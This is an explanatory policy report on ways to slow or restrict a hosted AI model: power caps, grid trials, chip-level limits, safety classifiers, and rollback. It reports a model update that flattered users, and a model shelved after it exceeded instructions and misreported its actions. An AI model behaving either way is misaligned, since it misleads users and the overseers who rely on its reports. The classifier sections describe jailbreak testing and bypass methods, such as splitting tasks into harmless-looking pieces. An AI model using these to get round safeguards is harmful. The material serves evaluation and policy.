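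Kim and colleagues worked with the largest models. Under a chat workload, they capped the power of the writing chips, which then drew 20% less, and slowed the clocks of the reading chips. The server produced 12% fewer tokens a second. Their efficiency figures imply that all eight chips together used about 26% less power. When they instead locked the writing chips' clock at a low speed, those chips used 37% less power, but output fell by 33%.

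| Test | Chips | Model | Limit or saving | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, light load | 1 H200 | About 4 billion weights | Cap of 280 watts | Less than 3% |
| Ma and colleagues, many long answers | 1 H200 | About 4 billion weights | Cap of 280 watts | Down by up to 44% |
| Luo and colleagues, one request at a time | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 27 billion weights | Cap of 400 watts per chip | None |
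| Luo and colleagues, one request at a time | 2 RTX PRO 6000 | 27 billion weights | Cap of 300 watts per chip | Down by 68% |
| Kim and colleagues, chat | 8 B200 | 480 billion weights | 26% less chip power | Down by 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, calibration | 2 B200 | 235 billion weights | Writing chip capped at 430 watts | Almost none |
| Kim and colleagues, calibration | 2 B200 | 235 billion weights | Writing chip capped at 350 watts | Down by 36% |

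Ma's group prefers locked clock speeds and Kim's group prefers power caps, but the disagreement is mostly about how low the cap is set. A cap has no effect if it is above the power the chip already draws. Kim's group set caps 10 to 20% below that level, low enough to take effect. All of Kim's co-authors work for Xenoscube, which has a commercial version of the control software. The group's main results cover only models that use part of their weights for each token. In an exploratory comparison, a model that uses all its weights gained about a fifth as much efficiency from the cap.

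An official would find it hard to choose the right wattage in advance. Kim's software takes about an hour to find it for each combination of model, number format, serving software and chip. In 30 runs on the same system, an early version mostly recommended caps between 460 and 500 watts, but some were as high as 808 watts, and two runs recommended no cap. An order that set a target for output or total power and left the chip settings to the operator would avoid this problem.

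Operators also need to check that a cap has been lifted. At the end of one day of Kim's tests, the command to remove NVIDIA's power-saving profile had no effect, and the chips stayed restricted until the researchers noticed.

### Trials in working data centres

Electricity companies, for their own reasons, also want AI data centres to use less power on request, and they have helped to test this. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial on 256 A100 chips at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On 1 and 3 May 2025, as demand on the local grids peaked, the cluster cut its power use by 25% for three hours.

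The control software, from Emerald AI, could cap chip power, pause jobs, or give a job fewer chips. Each job carried a label for the maximum slowdown its owner would accept over several hours, from none to 50%. The software chose a mix of these measures that met the utility's target without exceeding those maximums. To cap power on a server, it sent a new limit over the network, and NVIDIA's standard management tool applied it.

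A later trial in London cut power faster. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026) describes five days in December 2025 during which grid engineers sent 22 requests, some without warning, to a cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA chips. The cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds in one test and by 40% in about a minute in another. It also held cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours. During a long cut, the most important jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance.

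Anthropic took more than four hours to end access to Fable 5 in June 2026. If a data centre can shed a third of its load in under a minute, hardware is unlikely to delay a company that has already prepared for an order. The Phoenix utilities, however, asked for power to change gradually, over 15 minutes in each direction, and did not want it to jump above its earlier level afterwards. A government that throttled a very large site might have to observe the same limits.

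However, these trials spared the kind of work that an order against a running service would target. In Phoenix, the software slowed training and less urgent jobs but not real-time inference. The London cluster mostly trained and fine-tuned models, and it drew 130 kilowatts, far less than a commercial site. The reports come from the companies and utilities that ran the tests.

The closest trial to a throttled chat service, reported in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), used two clusters of 80 H100 chips, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. Both ran the same 32-billion-parameter model for simulated users. The researchers capped each Virginia chip at 375 watts for three hours, and users there waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer. The software that distributed requests detected the slowdown and moved about a tenth of the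 traffic to Illinois. Virginia's output fell, Illinois's rose by the same amount, and Illinois drew 3.1 kilowatts more power. An order that limited only one building would have left the total number of answers about the same.

Some efforts to make data centres' electricity demand flexible have moved beyond trials. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, lists contracts with five American utilities under which Google will reduce its electricity demand. Harder (2026) reported in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* that Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched an alliance in September 2026 to promote flexible data centres. Companies that join such programmes will have much of the software they would need to obey a throttling order.

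### Two cuts to the example service

Suppose each of the example service's 1,250 servers draws 10 kilowatts at full load, with 6 going to its eight accelerators and 4 to the processors, fans and other parts. Luo and colleagues measured a chip share of 55 to 59% on their server. The whole site then draws 12.5 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Switching off 625 servers halves the power draw to 6.25 megawatts and cuts capacity to 2.5 million tokens a second. At peak demand, the service then refuses as many requests as it would under a rate limit set at that capacity.

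Now suppose the company leaves every server on but slows the chips, with the same effect that Kim and colleagues measured on their eight-chip server. The power used by the chips in each server falls by 26%, to 4.44 kilowatts. The server's other parts still use 4 kilowatts, so the site's power falls by only about 16%, to 10.55 megawatts. Capacity drops by 12%, to 4.4 million tokens a second, which is still above the peak demand of 4 million, so the company turns nobody away. With 100 answers in progress on each server, an 800-token answer takes about 23 seconds instead of 20.

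If a government cut the power of every chip by a quarter, users would hardly notice. The measurement comes from one server and one model, so the real loss of output might be larger. But the cap would affect the number of answers at the busiest time only if it reduced output by more than a fifth.

### Megawatts, chips or tokens

Power caps alone could not halve the site's electricity use. The other parts of the servers draw 5 megawatts, which would leave 1.25 megawatts for 10,000 chips, or 125 watts each. That is less than half of the lowest cap in Ma's or Luo's tests. *PowerSlider* (2026), which studied cuts of up to 60%, also found that slower clocks could not save enough power for the deepest cuts under heavy load, so the system had to move the work onto fewer machines. The example company could instead switch off 510 servers and cap the chips in the other 740. It would then produce 2.6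 million tokens a second, slightly more than it could with 625 servers at full speed.

An order that halved token output would cut power use by much less than half if the servers stayed on. When Luo and colleagues reduced the load on their server from 16 requests a second to 2, it produced 60% fewer tokens but drew only 8% less power. A sensible operator would switch off idle servers to save money, but a limit on tokens would not require this.

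The company can also take less electricity from the grid without changing how the chips run. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists stored power and on-site generation among the ways a data centre can respond to the grid.

| What the order halves | A likely response | Tokens a second available | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers or chips | Switch off 625 servers | 2.5 million | 6.25 megawatts |
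| The site's power | Run 740 servers with capped chips | 2.6 million | 6.25 megawatts |
| Tokens | Refuse requests and leave every server on | 2.5 million | Perhaps 11.5 megawatts |
| Electricity from the grid | Use batteries or generators for half the load | 5 million | 12.5 megawatts, half of it from the grid |

Officials who want to relieve the grid should therefore set a limit in megawatts, measured at the site's grid connection. If they want the service to give fewer answers, they should limit tokens. A limit on the number of chips is easier to picture than either, but it needs to specify the type of chip, because a company with both old and new chips would otherwise switch off the old ones first.

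### How the effect can leak away

A company that loses half its servers can try to get more tokens from the rest by compressing the model, for example by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8. This halves the weight data the chip has to read for each step, so it can generate tokens almost twice as fast when reading the weights takes most of the time. In the best case, 625 of the example service's servers would produce nearly 5 million tokens a second again. The compressed model might make more mistakes, but it would not necessarily be safer. Switching users to a smaller model has a similar effect on output, but it also removes some of the original model's abilities.

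Larger batches also improve energy efficiency. *PALS* (Hankendi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that processing 64 requests at a time instead of one produced 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens for the same energy. Going from 32 to 64 added only 2% for one model and 7% for another, so a busy service probably already has most of this gain.

Using the freed chips to train the next model could be more serious. The example company would have 5,000 idle accelerators. If each had the H200's peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and training used 40% of it, the chips could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming a systemic risk, in about 58 days. The company could also keep the old model running on those chips for its own researchers.

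A government can close this gap by specifying what the freed chips may be used for. The strictest order would keep them switched off, which would make compliance easier to check but waste expensive hardware. A ban on all training would be too broad, since it would have stopped Anthropic from training the safety classifier it needed before Fable 5 returned. A better order might forbid using the freed chips to train or run more capable models, but allow safety work and service to customers of other models.

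If officials care only about the grid, the leak barely matters as long as the site stays below its megawatt limit. If they fear what the model can do, they should apply the limit to the model everywhere it runs, whatever its number format, and to the company's staff as well as its customers.

### Limits built into the chip

The methods described so far all depend on the operator carrying out the order. Some proposals would build the limit into the chip itself, so that it would work even if the operator refused or had obtained the chip illegally.

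An expiring licence would let a chip run at full speed only while it held a valid digital permit. The permit could cover a period of time or an amount of work, and officials could slow a data centre by not renewing its chips' permits. Nitzberg's proposal for chips that stop unless they receive a message every minute is an extreme form of this idea. With remote throttling, a chip would run at full speed until it received an authorised command to slow down. An attacker could therefore keep remotely throttled chips running by blocking the network, but licensed chips would eventually stop.

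A location check shows roughly where a chip is but does not slow it down. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Officials could use this to find smuggled chips or to confirm that a data centre is where its owner claims.

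Only the location check has advanced far in Congress. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would require the Commerce Department to issue standards for chip security mechanisms. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says these mechanisms may include export certificates, regular location checks and software that confirms a chip's identity. The bill is meant to keep chips out of China and does not aim to slow AI services in the United States.

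The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add it to the annual defence policy bill.

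The Senate version of the bill would give the Commerce Department a year to assess further mechanisms, including ones that verify what kind of work a chip is doing, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*. The department could then require them within two years, so such a rule could take effect as late as three years after the law passed.

The objection that attackers could take over a mandatory switch applies to chips as well. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that even location checks could compromise the systems that rely on these chips, including those in allied countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the checks, estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. It says the checks require no "kill switches, backdoors, or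 hardware changes" and would only add location to the temperature and power data that chips already report.

That reply is fairly convincing for location checks, because an attacker can do less with a chip that only reports its location than with one that accepts commands to slow down. The objection to remote throttling is much stronger. A stolen signing key could let an attacker slow thousands of data centres at once, and splitting the key among several organisations would reduce that danger without removing it. With expiring licences, a failure at the issuing office could stop chips that nobody meant to restrict.

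Even if engineers protect the chips well, a hospital in Germany or a bank in Japan may not want chips that the US government can slow down. The United States could let buyers inspect the design, or give an allied country its own keys for chips on its territory. Those measures might reassure allies, but if an ally had its own keys, the United States could no longer throttle those chips alone.

According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, trade associations say location technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Fund calls this a trap, because nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. Testing it on a few thousand chips before requiring it generally would meet both sides' reasonable concerns.

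Even a secure chip-level throttle would be a clumsy way to slow one hosted model, because the same chips may run a different company's model an hour later and the throttle would slow that one too. An operator willing to obey can instead apply the limit in software to the servers running the targeted model.

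## Capability gating: tests of classifiers and restricted access

A rate limit or a power cap slows requests for recipes and for attack code equally. Capability gating tries to stop only the attack code, so it depends on distinguishing between them. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 and is offered to the public behind a filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the shared model with its safeguards off wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88% of attempts, compared with 9% for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

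### From a filter to a guest list

The narrowest way to gate a model is a safety classifier with a fallback. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by applying a small formula to numbers the model already computes as it reads and writes. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model reads and scores the conversation, and the filter uses both scores to determine whether to block the request. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, a blocked request fails by default and returns a reason, so the customer's software must handle any retry with another model.

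Withdrawing a tool such as code execution is blunter. A model that cannot run code can still write an exploit but cannot test it. Officials like this kind of rule because it doesn't require guessing anyone's intentions, but it would also disable every programmer's coding agent. A developer can switch off only the tools it runs itself, and many business customers run the code on their own machines and send the results back to the model. To block this, the developer would have to make the API reject all such results.

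A cap on effort or task length affects all difficult work. *Behold Mythos!* lists five effort levels for Fable 5, from "low" to "max", and an order could forbid the top ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Mythos 5 on simulated networks, thought higher token limits would probably have improved the model's results, so lower ones would probably worsen them. But a mild cap might do little. In ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing with 16 milestones, Anthropic told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and its average rose only from 10.44 milestones to 10.75. Attackers can also split a long job into short ones to stay under a cap on task length.

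The bluntest method is to serve only vetted users, which denies everyone else even harmless requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the groups with access to Mythos 5 at launch as the partners in Anthropic's security programme, the US government and approved biology researchers. OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted versions of its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

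Vetting can establish whether a user has permission to do the work, which a classifier cannot tell from the text of a request. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own network, types much the same requests as a criminal hacker. Anthropic therefore expects to keep blocking this kind of work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. But a list of approved users tends to favour large organisations. A small water utility may need the help more than a bank does and be much less likely to get on the list. Anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions.

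### The filter built after the June order

Anthropic reported on 30 June that its new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but the company did not say how many. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment covered both the old and new safeguards, so it does not help much in judging what the new classifier added.

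The false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that look somewhat less dangerous than the ones it needs to stop, so that most requests let through by mistake are probably harmless. It calls this buffer the "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A weak bypass then unlocks only requests within the margin. Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique was of this kind.

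In July the company published the categories it uses to draw the line for cybersecurity:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, where attackers gain far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other public models cannot find. Fable 5 blocks these too.
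- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find. Many requests pass, but the safety margin catches a large share.
- Benign use, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing malware. Any block here is a false alarm.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August reduced biology fallbacks, in which an Opus model answers instead, by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments, generated new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get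 through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

A government that orders a company to block a subject by the next day should therefore expect a crude block. It could reasonably accept one at first and set a later deadline for narrowing it.

### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would block 990 harmful requests and 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 1,000 would be harmful. If staff spent a minute checking each blocked request, the company would need about 2,100 people working eight-hour days.

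Better detection hardly changes this. If the classifier caught 99.9% of harmful requests, it would stop nine more a day. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would block 950,000 fewer of them a day, and about one block in 50 would be justified. The example service, which gives 324 million answers a day, would have about 3.2 million false alarms daily at the 1% rate and 162,000 at the 0.05% rate.

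Fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Some users still get far more false alarms than others. A biologist or a security engineer may see them throughout the day, while a novelist may never see one.

The 99% figure applies to individual requests, and a persistent attacker can send many of them, as with random refusals under a rate limit. The company can at least suspend an account after repeated blocks, but wording that gets past a classifier once will probably work again.

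### Testing the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's question and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Its designers trained both on examples generated from written rules. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing required by 23%. At the example service's peak, this would raise the load from 4 million tokens a second to the equivalent of 4.92 million, using up nearly all the spare capacity.

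*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of this older type with three newer ones. The researchers, all at Anthropic, paid outside testers to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a serious weakness when a single technique produced answers to more than five of the questions, each of which they scored as at least half as complete as an unprotected model's answer.

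| System | Design | Serious weaknesses and attempts | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type | Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the answer together with the question | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | A cheap classifier screens everything and sends about 10% to a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
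| Final system | A probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% to a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system combines its two scores for suspicious traffic in a weighted sum:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. If the older system in the table used about as much compute as the original, the final one adds less than 1% to the model's compute. For the example service, that is equivalent to about 30,000 tokens a second at peak.

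The reduction in compute is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious weaknesses. If the final system were no better than the oldest, testers would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the payment scheme changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found a technique that worked generally against the two-stage system.

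Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two techniques that worked on the older system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between the two results is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a third technique that reduces accuracy less.

Fable 5's cyber filter uses the same design, and its tests covered long tasks as well as single answers. On ExploitBench it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns of work. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could try for up to 400 turns, start again after a block and divide a task into harmless-looking pieces. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its ordinary safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. In a public contest to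 attack Opus 4.8 behind a similar filter, about 100,000 attempts produced two bypasses, each of which worked for a single task. The contestants could not automate their attacks or step back after a block.

Outside testers got different results when they tried to jailbreak Fable 5. One unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. AISI's testers developed their own jailbreak, which within a few hours got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. AISI called these results interim and warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the filter's strength.

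The perfect score against 30 known techniques thus did not rule out a new one, which took an afternoon to find. The 99% figure for the Amazon technique has the same limitation, because Anthropic had that technique when it trained the classifier. Such a test can show that a repair worked, but not how many other techniques exist or how well the classifier would do against them. Holding some attacks back from training helps a little. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 conversations from people whose attacks they had never used in training, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But those attacks predated the test, and a real attacker can study the finished filter.

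The time skilled people need to get past a filter is a more useful measure than the percentage of attacks it blocks. Anthropic expects its cyber filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a much more modest claim than blocking 99% of attacks. An order to "block 99% of attacks" would encourage the company to test its filter against attacks the filter had already been trained on. A better order would require repeated attacks by outsiders who choose their own methods, and would set a deadline for fixing the weaknesses they find.

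### How bad is a bypass?

Since some bypasses will succeed, officials need a way to tell a nuisance from an emergency. Anthropic has drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, with which security teams rank ordinary software flaws. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

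- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks it helps with.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated level 0. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the company had no quick fix.

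Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any tool could find it, would have been serious. The same bypass would be at level 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By that logic, the Amazon technique would probably also score zero or close to it, since Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same work. The scale therefore includes the incremental test that favoured the company in June, and it would not suit officials who think a dangerous ability is enough by itself. Discoverability is also a problematic measure, because a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on it even though a foreign intelligence service might have found it independently.

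0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10, with 40% based on the share of companies and models affected. A technique that works on everyone's models would score high even though it might add little to what attackers can already do. This scoring suits a programme that pays for discoveries. Anthropic's scale is closer to what officials need when deciding whether to restrict a running service, provided someone other than the developer assigns the scores. Officials could then agree in advance, for example, that level 1 requires a repair within weeks and level 4 requires immediate suspension of the affected capability.

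### Which model answered?

Fallback makes a gated model hard to measure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes the difficulties several organisations had in testing Fable 5 at its launch. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and published a blended score. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, sometimes handing over to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the change in a separate log, which the testers had to search to find out which model had done the work. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic keeps every prompt for 30 days and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions.

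Vals AI found the largest gap on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure, so the filter must have stopped at least 37.6% of the questions. According to Forrester, Anthropic estimates that fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right, because most people do not work on graduate-level chemistry, but scientists who do would see fallback much more often.

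These testers knew that a switch could occur, but for one subject Anthropic had planned to limit the model without telling users. According to the system card published on 9 June, when someone asked for help with building advanced language models, Fable 5 would stay in place but become less effective, in a way "not visible to the user". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes methods such as changing the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026), which would be about 97,000 requests a day for the example service.

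Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for "the wrong tradeoff" and its explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it for gaps. Anthropic said a hidden one could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and would let it launch sooner. Blocked requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8.

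The explanation for degrading answers in secret is sound as engineering, because attackers learn from visible refusals and a spy who receives subtly bad code may waste a month. But an honest researcher whom the classifier has misjudged may also waste a month, and won't know to appeal because nothing appears to be wrong. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports fears that academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for public-interest AI research. Once a company admits to secretly degrading some answers, any user who gets a poor answer has reason to suspect that it was degraded on purpose.

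Governments may be tempted to order hidden restrictions for the same reasons. The objection is stronger here because customers could not challenge an order they did not know about. A sensible compromise is to announce which subjects are restricted and tell users when a request is blocked, but keep the exact thresholds and training examples private. Anthropic's published list of cyber categories comes close to this.

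### Leaving the ability out

All these gates leave the dangerous ability in the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to weaken the hacking ability itself before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It aimed to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

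Moonshot noticed that its model got better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work. It then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

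The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the data therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two generations. Companies rarely publish comparisons with and without such a measure. This one suggests that most of the skill needed for hacking is general programming skill. Removing more data might reduce hacking skill further, but would probably start to harm programming too.

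For a company under an emergency order, this method is far too slow, because it means repeating months of training. It also takes the ability away from everyone, whereas Anthropic can give hospitals' security teams Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 from the same weights. Its advantage is that it survives a download. A classifier runs on the developer's servers, and someone who runs the weights at home can simply leave it out. (Such a person can also train the model further on the missing material.)

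AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Five months after Fable 5 returned, people who cannot get past its filter can download a model about as capable on those tests. In July AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on such tasks, so a gate on a hosted model gives defenders roughly that long to repair their systems.

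## Rollback, recall and copies beyond the company's control

A company that cannot wait weeks for a better filter can roll back to an earlier model. Users keep a working service but lose whatever the newer version added, good and bad. A recall removes a model without necessarily replacing it. Anthropic called the June 2026 order a recall, objecting to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The EU's definition of a recall, which includes disabling a product already in use, fits the case fairly well. For many customers the effect was closer to a rollback, because the older Claude models kept running.

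### The steps of a rollback

1. The company keeps the earlier version. This includes the weights, the software that served them, the classifiers, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation).
2. It loads the old weights into the chips' memory.
3. It tests the loaded model on questions whose answers it recorded when that version was last in service.
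4. It moves traffic in stages, for example 5% at a time.
5. It watches for errors after each stage, and sends the traffic back to the newer model if they rise.

Suppose the example service's old model has 1,000 gigabytes of weights, and each server reads them from its own disks at 10 gigabytes a second, so loading takes 100 seconds per server. Moving 5% of the traffic to the old model every ten minutes takes 20 stages, or 200 minutes, so operators spend nearly all of the rollback monitoring the service.

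The company could go much faster if it had to. Eight H200 chips have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory between them, so a server with those chips cannot hold both versions and has to leave service while it loads. At peak demand the service needs 1,000 of its 1,250 servers, so 250 can load at once. Without any testing, five rounds of 100 seconds each would convert the whole fleet in a little over eight minutes. If the servers had to fetch the weights from a central store that delivered 1,000 gigabytes a second in total, loading alone would take about 21 minutes.

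The slow stages catch faults. At peak, 5% of traffic produces 150,000 answers in ten minutes, so a fault that spoils one answer in 10,000 would appear about 15 times in the first stage. A fault that spoils one answer in a million would probably go unnoticed.

An order complicates this procedure. If the rollback began at the peak, the newer model would still write about 28 million answers before the last stage. The fifth step also depends on the company being allowed to return to the newer model. An order would forbid that, so the company would have to refuse requests if the old version failed. Officials who consider the newer model too dangerous to run for another three hours could require the company to stop it before starting the old one. As a compromise, five stages of 20% would take 50 minutes and still leave some chance of noticing a serious fault.

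### Reversals at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented rollback followed a bad update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for most users. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

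OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on the company's test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

The fault was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and started a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. That is about seven times as long as the example service's 200 minutes. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back overnight, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

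A government could ask for the same quick patch and then a rollback. But a system prompt change only instructs the model to behave differently, so it would be a poor remedy for a model that can write working exploits.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it retired eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, without notice. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt both. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was in the menu by default for all paying users, including business and education customers, according to VentureBeat, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

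OpenAI could restore GPT-4o to ChatGPT quickly partly because it had never stopped running the model for API customers. A model that a company has switched off everywhere would take longer to restore.

A company ordered to restore last month's weights might not restore last month's service, because the service also depends on the software, settings and instructions used to run the model. Willison reports in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests for 56.5 hours in late August 2025 because of an update to the software that serves the model. Anthropic rolled back that software. In April 2026, it traced complaints about Claude to a lower default setting for reasoning, a bug that cleared the memory of old sessions, and an instruction to be brief that hurt the model's programming. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20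 April.

Cancelling a launch avoids the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it could exceed a user's instructions and misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). No customer had built anything on the model yet.

The companies chose the pace of all these reversals, and most of the faults involved quality. A company facing daily fines would accept more disruption to finish sooner, so 24 hours is probably a conservative estimate for a rollback on a developer's own platform.

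### What breaks when the model changes

Business software often asks for a particular version of a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which ends in a date. If the developer withdraws that version, the program gets an error, as happened to Netlify's customers in June. If the developer serves an earlier model under the same name, the program keeps running but its results change. The older model might misread instructions adjusted for the newer one, or return a table in a format that the next program cannot read. Most people would prefer the silent switch to an error, but a bank that tested its software on one version would want to know about the change.

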